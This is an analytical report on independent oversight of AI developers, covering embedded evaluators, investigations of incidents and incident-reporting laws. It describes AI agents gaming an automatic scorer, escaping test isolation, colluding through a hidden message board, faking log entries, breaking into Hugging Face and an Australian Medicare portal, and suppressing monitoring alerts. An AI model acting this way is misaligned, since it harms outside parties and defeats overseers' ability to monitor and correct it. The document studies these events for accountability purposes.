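Random sampling alone would give METR only a rough estimate of how often misbehaviour occurred. If it read 10,000 attempts chosen at random and found no misbehaviour, it could be 95 per cent confident that the true rate was below about 3 in 10,000. A hypothetical run of ten million attempts could then still include almost 3,000 bad ones. To do better, METR has to search for suspicious attempts, which takes some knowledge of how the tasks worked and where cheating would help, knowledge that OpenAI's engineers already have.

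OpenAI also expects METR to test its monitoring again. But according to Mother Jones, OpenAI concedes in a footnote to its announcement that the alignment assessment will be "less expansive" than METR proposed in October. METR's ideal was for evaluators to have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions, including training code and the company's simulation tools.

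Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, has six weeks from early December to examine the tests OpenAI uses to catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score by cheating at the task). These tests are a good target because OpenAI relies on them to judge whether a model behaves well, so a flaw in them could make a series of models look safer than they are. Transluce can read the models' raw reasoning and many transcripts from past training and testing, and can use some of its own tools. It can ask for more access during the project, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

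At least one of the models open to Transluce is for internal use only, and the agreement forbids Transluce to publish results about such models. This exception is awkward because outsiders cannot test internal models themselves. If Transluce discovered that the tests worked on released models but failed on a more capable internal model, it could tell OpenAI but not the public. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions directly to the committee if complaints to its OpenAI contact and to executives don't resolve them. This lets the evaluators bypass managers who might prefer to bury a finding, although the committee is itself part of OpenAI.

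Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works, and will help OpenAI monitor training runs and correct bad behaviour. OpenAI says its own researchers are the primary audience, although Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks "a lot like Goodfire doing contract work for OpenAI", and he cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion but that Goodfire turned it down. He still welcomes the help with interpretability. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but counting Goodfire as an independent check on the company would be misleading.

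### Redactions and attestation

Apollo's agreement lets OpenAI ask for the removal of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but OpenAI can't ask for a finding to be removed simply because it is unfavourable. This rules out the most blatant censorship, but it is harder to apply when a finding is both confidential and embarrassing, as the most serious ones are likely to be. For example, a description of how a model evaded a monitor would embarrass OpenAI and might also teach other people how to evade it. OpenAI could sincerely cite the security risk while also being glad to avoid the embarrassment, and readers would have no way to tell.

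A stricter rule applies to what employees tell Apollo. Apollo can publish this information only if OpenAI confirms it in a formal statement, called an attestation, or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo over lunch that a monitoring system was switched off for two weeks during training. Apollo asks OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI does, Apollo can publish the statement, which carries more weight than an anonymous remark. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo has to find the gap in the monitoring records, which it can do only if someone kept them and it has access to them. If it can't find the gap, the public learns only that OpenAI declined to confirm something, and perhaps roughly what it concerned.

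The rule has a reasonable purpose, since employees misremember, repeat rumours and describe systems they only half understand, and an outsider may misunderstand even an accurate remark. A requirement to check such remarks would ordinarily be good practice, but this rule is a problem because the company under review supplies the confirmation.

A request for attestation can also expose the person who talked. If only five engineers knew that the monitoring was off and Apollo asks OpenAI to confirm it, OpenAI can infer that one of them probably mentioned it. Apollo could disguise the request by asking about many systems at once, or wait until it had found the same fact in a document. But an engineer deciding whether to speak can't be sure that Apollo will manage to do either.

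### Why staff have to be willing to talk

Outside evaluators need to talk with employees as well as see files and systems, because much of what they need to know is not written down. For example, someone may have given a warning in a meeting that nobody recorded. A developer can therefore grant access to every system it owns and still leave an evaluator badly informed if its employees say as little as possible.

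A company controls this access because it can decide who has permission to talk and it influences how safe people feel when they do.

Mother Jones reports that OpenAI will choose which staff Apollo may speak to, and that Transluce may speak only to researchers OpenAI has approved. Transluce's own announcement does not mention this limit on whom it may speak to, but says that OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff who come to work there. Pravda.ru's *Independent researchers claim OpenAI communication protocols hinder deep safety audits*, a weak source that appears to rewrite a story by the American broadcaster NPR, says that assessors can ask to speak to someone who is not on the approved list but must involve OpenAI's management first. It also says that they have no access to internal messaging such as Slack. An approved list has legitimate uses, such as protecting unrelated secrets and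 sparing engineers constant interruption. But it works badly for finding out what the company does not already know or does not want to discuss, because whoever draws up the list has to guess in advance who will have something relevant to say.

OpenAI dismissed three employees in October 2026. Two of them link the dismissals to their contact with outside evaluators, but the reason is disputed and the link rests on their account. A dismissal that follows contact with an evaluator is not necessarily punishment for it. Companies can have good grounds to dismiss people who mishandle confidential information or break other rules, even if those people have also talked to an evaluator.

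Other employees, though, have to decide whether to talk to evaluators before anyone has settled such a dispute. They know that colleagues lost their jobs and that two of them blame their contact with evaluators. Someone with a mortgage, or a visa that depends on the job, may reasonably keep quiet even if they think OpenAI is probably right. OpenAI could reduce that fear by stating in writing that staff may speak to evaluators without asking a manager, and by letting an outsider review any dismissal that follows such a conversation. A legislature could impose similar protections, but it could not oblige an engineer to volunteer a suspicion that no one had asked about.

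Anthropic has at least given the opposite instruction, encouraging staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment. The real test of that instruction will come when an employee tells METR something damaging to the company and METR publishes it.

### Does OpenAI's programme amount to employee-level access?

Many AI safety researchers say OpenAI's new safety programme falls far short of what the company promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mother Jones reports that OpenAI has the final say on much of what assessors investigate and gives each of them different terms. Tomek Korbak, a former OpenAI employee, had been the technical contact for outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in. Pravda.ru reports that he wrote that the programme treats auditors as contractors for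 particular tasks.

The best evidence for the critics comes from Transluce, one of the assessors, which writes that its access goes beyond what outside evaluators have generally had but is "not comparable" to employee-level or employee-like access. Transluce had every reason to describe its agreement generously, so this more or less settles the matter for its pilot. Apollo has longer and apparently wider access, but OpenAI still chooses whom Apollo can speak to, and can withhold information because sharing it would be technically infeasible, risk a security breach or reveal intellectual property.

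In reply, an OpenAI spokesperson told NPR, according to Pravda.ru, that the industry has no established standards for embedded evaluation and that the company expects these relationships to deepen. The first claim is partly fair, since Anthropic also wrote in September that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. But METR had published its proposals a month before OpenAI's announcement, and Transluce plans to describe its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. OpenAI could have adopted either as a starting point.

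More importantly, Altman's promise did not need an industry standard, because he had offered employee-level access and OpenAI knows what its employees can do. If a safety researcher there can message any colleague without a manager's permission and an assessor can't, the assessor has less access than an employee. People could disagree about which employees to compare assessors with, since few people in any large company can read its legal advice or all of its customers' data. Anthropic chose its risk assessment teams, which is sensible because they do similar work. Comparing OpenAI's assessors with its own safety researchers would be just as easy.

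The promise of deeper access may be more plausible than its critics allow. OpenAI called this a first phase, and it and Transluce have agreed that they intend to carry out a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, though they have not settled the details. Anthropic's terms also improved quickly. In the spring it could veto METR's review of its risk report, and by October it had given up any veto over METR's findings. But OpenAI delivered less in November than it had specifically promised in September, and no outside party can make it deliver the rest. The agreement for 2027 will show whether the first phase was a cautious beginning. If Transluce can then choose whom it interviews and publish results about internal models, OpenAI will have answered most of the criticism.

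Mowshowitz thinks the programme breaks Altman's commitment but that people should still be glad of it, because OpenAI voluntarily chose credible assessors for valuable work. That seems right, since an outside study of whether OpenAI's own safety tests work is useful even if the assessors can't read the company's Slack messages.

### Can six people cover a company of thousands?

Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* collected reactions to METR's arrangement from the security industry. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, said, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He pointed out that large banks have teams of resident examiners, with rotating staff and decades of practice. Because employees produce so much material, Krell expects six people to spend most of their time keeping up with risk reviews, training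 records, incident reports and test results, with little left for experiments of their own. In his experience of security audits, two auditors find real problems in the areas they have time to reach, and their report contains very little about the rest.

METR's November report gives a rough idea of what such a team can do. It took 27.5 person-weeks and about fifteen interviews. Six people working full time for 46 weeks a year would supply 276 person-weeks, enough for about ten studies of that size, with 150 interviews in all. Apollo's six people will have roughly 100 person-weeks at OpenAI if all of them work full time, nearly four times the labour behind the November report. Either amount of work could answer a few well-chosen questions, but it is nowhere near enough to check everything that a company of thousands does.

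Evaluators find it much harder to discover a problem that no one has told them to look for. Imagine a company of 4,000 employees, ten of whom know that managers kept a model running after it broke into a server. If evaluators interview 150 employees at random in a year, they have about a 32 per cent chance of interviewing at least one of the ten. If each of the ten would mention the incident only half the time, the chance of hearing about it falls to about 17 per cent. Doubling the team and the number of interviews raises it back to about 32 per cent. If the company decides which employees can be interviewed and leaves out all ten, the chance is zero however large the team is.

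If employees can approach the evaluators, and each of the ten has a 20 per cent chance of doing so during the year, the evaluators have an 89 per cent chance of hearing from at least one. If fear of dismissal cuts each person's chance to 2 per cent, the evaluators' chance drops to 18 per cent. The calculation assumes that the ten decide independently, which is too optimistic because the same rumour about a dismissal would frighten all of them. Real evaluators would also choose whom to interview better than chance would. But on any reasonable numbers, a small team that employees trust will hear about more than a large team they avoid.

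AI agents can help embedded evaluators with the volume of documents. The outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in gave much of their reading to AI agents, although Mother Jones quotes their admission that the agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Such agents may be good enough to pick out which of thousands of incident reports are worth reading, but they are less suited to working out why a manager overruled a warning.

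Krell would still rather have the six evaluators than none, and would judge Anthropic by whether it adds more as its models become more capable. Anthropic controls that number too, since it provides the desks, laptops and permission to enter.

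## Investigating the Hugging Face break-in from the developer's records

Unlike embedded evaluators, investigators who arrive after an accident already know that something went wrong and roughly when, but they still need records of it. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face had logs of what the agents did on its machines. Only OpenAI had the agents' instructions, most of their messages to one another and the reasoning they wrote down as they worked.

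### From the first alerts to the reports

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a piece of software using one particular flaw. It had switched off some usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and the agents were supposed to work without contact with one another or the open internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, there had been signs since May that this isolation was failing. Agents in training had started leaving notes for each other in an internal software library, and around 26 May one of OpenAI's teams noticed the notes and some forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to an ExploitGym run. The on-call team advised that the run did not have to stop.

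A week later the agents' activity took the library offline, and staff discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI shut that system down, closed the gaps it had found and restarted the tests on 7 July. The leaders responsible for detecting incidents still had not understood that there was a message board, or why it mattered.

Agents in the new run set up another board on 8 July and reached the internet. They attacked Hugging Face from 11 July until the company cut them off on 13 July. Most of them ran on an unreleased research model. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes this model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, the public model that also took part.

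Hugging Face first made the attack public on 16 July, in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company had detected the intrusion itself, reconstructed it from more than 17,000 recorded events and reported it to law enforcement. It could tell that AI agents had carried out the attack, but not which model they ran on.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. After a new alert on 19 July, OpenAI's staff looked again at the ExploitGym agents, and on 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside the company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, and that its own inquiry had found the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI made its findings public on 21 July. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*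 reports that Hugging Face's chief executive believed OpenAI had "no malicious intent".

The first public evidence came from the victim, although OpenAI had been receiving alerts for weeks. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed some signs and failed to act on others, and OpenAI conceded that some of them could have prompted an earlier response. OpenAI would probably have discovered the break-in soon anyway, since the alert of 19 July did not depend on Hugging Face. But the earlier takeover of the software library, which had no outside victim, became public only because of the inquiry into the later attack. A victim with a weaker security team might also have missed the break-in.

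### What the victim's logs could not explain

On 24 July, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding more details about the attack from OpenAI, which promised a technical report but gave no date. By 29 July, Hugging Face had published its own detailed post-mortem without waiting for OpenAI's. Fortune quotes Adrien Carreira, one of the employees who worked on the post-mortem, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

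At that stage both companies thought the agents had been looking for answers to the test. This was a reasonable reading of the logs, because the agents had searched for private datasets that might contain solutions. The agents' reasoning, which Hugging Face could not see, later pointed to a different main motive. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and were trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

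Hiding the answers better might have prevented the break-in if the agents had mainly wanted answers. But agents trying to deceive the scorer have a reason to attack anything that might contain information about it, including their own developer's systems.

### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 July that METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit that studies AI safety, would assess the models' behaviour. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood describe their work in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models.

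The investigators agreed on seven questions with OpenAI: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they concealed anything, whether they worked together, and whether the design of the test contributed. OpenAI added the last question and set the period to be covered, 26 June to 13 July. The effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs were out of scope. None of the questions therefore covered the 27 June decision to let the run continue, although it was made during that period.

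To OpenAI's credit, it disclosed that decision itself. CrowdStrike, a security company, helped validate key findings, but it was working for OpenAI and its lawyers. The outside investigators did not see OpenAI's report before both reports came out on 26 August, and checking its claims was not part of their job.

OpenAI could redact anything non-public except the broad scope and terms of the work. It allowed only thirty verbatim extracts from the models' reasoning, while the private version had more than a hundred, so the investigators paraphrased others. They wrote that, apart from what the text noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also acknowledged that they had considered the risk of discouraging other developers from inviting investigators when making judgment calls in drafting and negotiating redactions.

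OpenAI provided more evidence with each visit. At the start of the first visit, it provided about 80 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, and a partial copy of the message board. It added about 200 more transcripts and a fuller copy of the board during that visit, but the fuller copy came too late for the investigators to draw confident conclusions. On 3 August they proposed a broader set of data, but offered to proceed without it if they could describe the gaps. OpenAI chose to proceed without it, saying that the full set would take substantial extra time.

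On their second visit, the investigators tested how complete their transcripts were. They picked 100 messages at random from the board, 15 of which concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and searched their transcripts for the agents that had written those 15. They found only three. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six, then ran a larger test which suggested that the transcripts covered roughly 30 per cent of the relevant activity. It invited the investigators back and gave them about 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had. This time they traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that produced them, and believed that six more came from agents whose transcripts they had.

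This check made the investigators less dependent on OpenAI's assurances. If OpenAI had withheld an agent's transcript, that agent's messages would have appeared on the board without an author. To hide the agent completely, OpenAI would have had to remove its messages and other agents' replies to them. The check could not reveal agents that never used the main board, and both sets of records came from OpenAI. But it probably helped the investigators get more data, because otherwise OpenAI would have been publishing alongside a report that said most of the relevant activity was missing.

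### Leaving the reading to AI agents

Most of the transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process). If they averaged five million tokens, or very roughly 3.7 million words, one person reading full time would need about six weeks to read one and well over a century to read all 1,300. Wijk and colleagues therefore gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which wrote more than a thousand pages of findings.

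Some of the agents' analysis was wrong. One agent overlooked a large amount of data when preparing an early chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described how an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent label, but did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators had another agent review the case, it suggested that the behaviour might be less concerning than it looked, because the other agents on the message board had approved it.

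The investigators spot-checked what they could but expected that errors remained. They also could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol, which they used as an analyst, had lied to them. Using it was questionable because about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack had run on the same model.

The alternatives were poor. OpenAI's safety filters hindered the analysis until OpenAI provided access without them. Hugging Face had run into the same problem with commercial models and switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own computers. Outside investigators could do the same only if the developer let the records leave the building or installed another company's model where the records were kept. Wijk and colleagues had neither arrangement. When they added an example while writing off site, they sometimes could not check it against the transcript.

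### Findings, assurances and gaps

The records supported the main findings well. About 1,200 agents used the message board to send more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task and took part anyway. A search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that did. The evidence on motive was weaker. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, the analysis classified about 60 as mainly interested in the scorer and about 30 as mainly interested in solutions or other agents' work, but the investigators did not have time to check these classifications closely.

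The investigators took several other things on OpenAI's word. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and they saw no sign of redaction. It also attested that no critical steps were missing between 26 June and 6 July, a period from which they saw one transcript and no messages. OpenAI told them that switching to a fresh copy of the software library on 6 July had erased the old message board. It also wrote in its technical report that it had preserved the old system's storage. Both statements can be true, and if the old messages survive in that storage, a later investigator could ask to read them.

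OpenAI also told the investigators that the main model was for research and not intended for production. In July, it had called the model "pre-release", according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). That may only have meant that the model was unreleased. But customers would have more to worry about if it had been an early version of the next product, and outsiders could not tell from transcripts whether it was.

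The investigators still did not know why a large share of the agents stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July, which ended much of the attack before Hugging Face locked out the rest. They also could not be sure that the records were intact. At least 96 transcripts contained entries that agents had faked to see whether they could, and more skilful fakes might have escaped notice. Agents had also gained control of the system that held the message board by 19 July, a day before OpenAI copied the board. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had materially altered the board, but could not rule it out.

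### METR's proposal for such investigations

On 28 July, the day before it agreed terms with OpenAI, METR had published a proposal for investigating incidents of this kind. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises the proposal. METR thought a full investigation might take weeks or months, but that a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner.

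| What METR proposed | What the August investigation did |
|---|---|
| Establish which models took part, in what conditions and with what safeguards | Identified the models and their instructions; did not assess the safeguards |
| Follow the agents' reasoning, and any collusion or deception | Studied all three in detail |
| Ask whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances | Out of scope |
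| Run the models and try to reproduce the behaviour | Had no access to the main model |
| Read complete transcripts and interview staff | Read nearly complete transcripts for the main board; spoke to nine researchers in some depth |
| Search the training data, and perhaps retrain without parts of it | Out of scope |
| Judge whether the planned repairs would remove the cause | Out of scope |

The August investigation was of the narrower kind, and it was done well. It established what the agents did and much of their reasoning, but left OpenAI to explain why it had trained models that would behave this way.

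That explanation is hard to get from transcripts alone. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on "model forensics", argues that a harmful action does not by itself prove that a model has harmful aims, and that closer study of alarming behaviour has mostly turned up benign explanations. OpenAI attributes the break-in to an unusual combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents that diverted them. Someone with access to the main model could test this by giving it the same task in a sealed copy of the environment, first without the message board, then with a solvable task, then with a plain instruction to stop if the task proved impossible. If the model still attacked outside systems, OpenAI's explanation would look too reassuring.

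The training history matters as much. OpenAI says the research model trained during the weeks when agents had an unintended message board and a route to the internet. Training may have rewarded agents for using them. If so, a more secure test environment would not remove the habit. One OpenAI researcher told the investigators that agents had learned to collaborate with each other in some of their training. OpenAI reports that it has searched millions of past runs for misbehaviour, but the outside investigators could not repeat that search.

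Even OpenAI's researchers could not use the main model by then, because the company had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. This was a sensible way to contain the model, but it also prevented the most useful experiment. OpenAI still has the model, so it could restore it with safeguards for a later investigation.

### Anthropic's invitation

Anthropic reported incidents of its own on 30 July. It had reviewed 141,006 of its cybersecurity test runs and found six in which Claude models had reached the live systems of three organisations. A contractor, Irregular, ran the test environment. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left a connection open. One model, Claude Opus 4.7, carried on after concluding that it had probably reached a real system. According to the Japanese site TechFeed, Runtime Wire reported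 on 10 September that Anthropic had formally asked METR to investigate.

The outcome of the request is unclear. METR's publications list includes two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report, dated 20 October and 5 November, but no separate report on the incidents. The list also omits the Hugging Face investigation, so the absence of a report there proves little. Anthropic had meanwhile given METR's embedded team a remit that covers incidents, so that team may have continued the work. No rule requires either organisation to publish the results or to say that the investigation has ended.

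Irregular ran the environment, so it presumably has some of the records too, and an investigator could compare the two sets. OpenAI ran its tests on its own systems, which made the company harder to replace.

### Compulsory records and an investigator with legal powers

OpenAI is not the only source of records about what happened outside the company. Hugging Face kept its own logs, and the other services the agents used presumably did too. With those logs and the server name Hugging Face had found, police could probably have traced the attack to OpenAI eventually. They could then have demanded its records, but police in a criminal inquiry look for somebody to charge and may have little interest in how training shaped a model.

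A record-keeping law would help with the gaps the outside investigators found. Their transcripts lacked times for individual actions, so the investigators had to estimate them. Automatic resets had wiped records of some activity, and the agents had tampered with some entries. The law could require developers to time-stamp every action, store the records where agents cannot alter them, and keep them for a year, along with alerts and staff decisions about those alerts. METR argued in October that companies should protect the tools that record agents' behaviour as security-critical infrastructure.

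Storage would cost very little, since 50,000 transcripts of five million tokens each would take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary disk. Secrecy is a better reason for developers to object, because a competitor could learn a great deal from a year of raw reasoning, and a thief would know where to find it. Someone also has to read the records and notice what is in them. On 27 June OpenAI's staff had enough information to connect the alert with the message board, but they let the run continue.

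Air accident investigations offer a model for the investigator's role. Large airliners must carry recorders built to survive a crash. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board can demand records and testimony. The board invites the aircraft's manufacturer to take part because it needs the manufacturer's engineers, but it chooses the questions and writes the conclusions itself.

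An equivalent body for AI could have interviewed the on-call staff, extended the inquiry back to May and insisted on the larger dataset on 3 August. It could have ordered OpenAI to restore the main model in a sealed environment and published its findings without OpenAI's approval. OpenAI decided all of these matters in 2026, and none needed its special knowledge.

The experiments are harder to run without OpenAI. A government with enough computing power could run a copy of the model, but it would also need the software that turned the model into an agent, the test environment and people who understood both. Searching the training history would take even more help. An investigator could order OpenAI's engineers to help and then check their work, for example by choosing the experiments and rerunning a random selection. OpenAI would still be an essential implementer of that part of the inquiry,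 but it would have much less control over the findings.

Compulsion might also make people less candid. Wijk and colleagues found OpenAI's researchers forthcoming while the company was still working out what had happened. Engineers who expect their answers to reach a courtroom will bring lawyers and say less. American aviation law eases this problem by keeping the Board's reports out of lawsuits for damages, and an AI law could do the same while leaving the underlying records open to the courts.

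Air-accident investigators usually know when an accident has happened, but someone investigating an AI developer may not. The agents' takeover of OpenAI's software library in June damaged nothing outside the company, so even an investigator with all these powers would have had no reason to open a case unless someone at OpenAI had reported it.

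## Reporting incidents after the Medicare portal breach

In September 2026, OpenAI told the Australian government that one of its agents had broken into a government health statistics website twelve weeks earlier. The officials who ran the site had not noticed the break-in. The government later released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the case, which make it possible to trace the delay.

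### Twelve weeks from break-in to email

OpenAI had asked the agent to research public spending on medicine for an internal test. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which reconstructs events from the released documents, the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency. It then tried a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system, run by Services Australia. The agent found a way to run commands on the portal's server without a password. It read parts of the internal program files and wrote a small test file to the server. This happened on 18 June in California and early on 19 June in Australia. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records, and ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the portal doesn't hold any.

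After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI reviewed billions of past test and training runs. Its security team had recorded the Medicare portal break-in by 12 August, during that review. OpenAI emailed Services Australia on 10 September.

Detecting the break-in therefore took about 54 days, and telling the victim took another 29. (TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* gives a total of 84 days because it counts from the American date to the Australian one.) The two delays need different remedies. A promise to report quickly would not have shortened the first, because apparently nobody at OpenAI knew about the break-in. That delay might have lasted much longer if the Hugging Face attack had not made OpenAI search its records.

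The second delay was OpenAI's choice. The company told ITPro and others that it had spent the time "validating and investigating the facts". Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that he called the response "not good enough" and said the company had learned to inform people even when it had only partial information.

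Companies have a reason to check alerts before reporting them, since forwarding every one would send agencies too many false alarms. But while OpenAI checked, the flaw in the portal stayed open to anyone else who found it. Services Australia also had to do its own checking afterwards, and it could have started in August with whatever OpenAI knew then.

The government lost some time too. OpenAI had emailed a mailbox for security tips from the public, and nobody saw the message for almost 36 hours. Services Australia confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office heard on 19 September. The portal stayed online for roughly 89 days after the break-in, and the agency was responsible for fewer than six of them.

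Kwon agreed at the hearing that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Services Australia staff later used the agency's own logs to check OpenAI's account of what the agent had done. So OpenAI was essential for alerting the agency to the breach, but much less so for verifying what had happened once the agency knew where to look.

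Reporting the breach to the government also did not make it public. The minister's staff worried that OpenAI would announce it before they were ready, and the agency's security chief planned to ask the company to publish nothing without mutual agreement. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach in late September. An agency whose website has just failed has its own reasons to keep quiet, which is an argument for sending incident reports to another authority too.

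### What three sets of rules require

Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting, which Australia is considering. California already requires it under SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026 and covers companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the law's text. New York's RAISE Act, which is closely modelled on SB 53, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed the final version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the New York State Senate publishes the amended text. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is voluntary, but developers can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act.

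| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as an incident | Death or injury from tampering with or theft of model weights, or from loss of control of a model; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk | The same | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights; serious cybersecurity breaches |
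| When the clock starts | When the developer discovers the incident | When the developer determines that there has been an incident, or knows enough to believe so reasonably | When the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours, or 24 hours in the same emergency | 2 to 15 days depending on the harm; 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach |
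| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | Under the AI Act, 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Internal deployment | Covered | Covered if the company develops, deploys or operates the model at least partly in New York | Uncertain for a model that the company never places on the EU market |

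The Medicare break-in would probably not have counted as an incident under either American law. Both define a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing, in a single event, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. Of the four kinds of incident, only deception of the developer can count when no one has been harmed. The Medicare agent broke into a stranger's server, which is different from deceiving OpenAI. Kolt and colleagues' proposal that developers report near misses would go much further than either law.

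A later disclosure fits the definition better. In early October OpenAI reported that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI also reported this to California as a critical safety incident, because SB 53 exempts such reports from the state's public records law. California will publish only anonymised totals, starting in 2027.

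The European list covers cybersecurity breaches only if they are serious, and Services Australia rated this one as low in impact. The agent was also internal, and the damage occurred outside Europe.

If the break-in had been reportable in all three jurisdictions and OpenAI had discovered it on 12 August, the deadline would have been 15 August in New York, 17 August in Europe and 27 August in California. Each deadline would have shortened the second delay by at least two weeks but would not have shortened the first.

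New York's trigger is also stricter than California's. A developer in California could argue that it had not "discovered" an incident until it had finished checking the facts. In New York the 72 hours start once the developer has grounds for a reasonable belief, so it would have to report first and correct the details later, which both laws allow. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* presents the shorter deadline and the reasonable-belief trigger as improvements on California's law.

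Under both laws, however, the report goes to a state office. Except under the emergency rule, neither law requires the developer to tell anyone else, including the owner of the computer its agent entered. OpenAI could have filed its report in Sacramento on time without telling Services Australia. A legislature could fix this by adding one sentence that requires developers to notify the owner too.

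OpenAI told the Australian hearing that it would now notify affected parties immediately. On 16 September it had published a framework for disclosing incidents to the public. According to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*, OpenAI promised in the framework to favour transparency "even when significance is uncertain". An Australian official's email, citing news coverage, gives the deadlines as six business days for incidents that are "ready for disclosure" and twelve for those that need a minor investigation. These deadlines are short, but OpenAI decides when an incident is ready.

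### California's lawsuit

OpenAI volunteered its account to Australia, while California used subpoenas to get answers. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was so dissatisfied with those answers that he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* is based on two laws. Under the state's Unfair Competition Law, Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it built and tested its models, and let agents enter other people's systems without permission. He also alleges that testing dangerous models with poor safeguards is a public nuisance because it exposes anyone with a connected computer to harm. The title page does not cite SB 53, although the Unfair Competition Law allows the state to sue over breaches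 of other statutes.

California says OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) notes that this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* stresses that these are cases the company reported, not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. The figure does not mean there were 80 attacks like the one on Hugging Face, because an agent that reached the internet for a few seconds and an agent that stole passwords might each count as one. Without descriptions of the cases, outsiders can't tell how many were serious.

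California says OpenAI refused to supply those descriptions. According to the complaint, the company answered the subpoenas with public information, blog posts and "redacted copies of a few dozen external communications". If that is accurate, the subpoenas produced a count of events but very little that explains them. California can ask a judge to order OpenAI to hand over more, but the state would still depend on OpenAI's staff to search their records and recognise what they found.

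OpenAI rejects the accusation of stonewalling. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. He said the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general and would continue to do so. He told the Associated Press that since July OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from their instructions.

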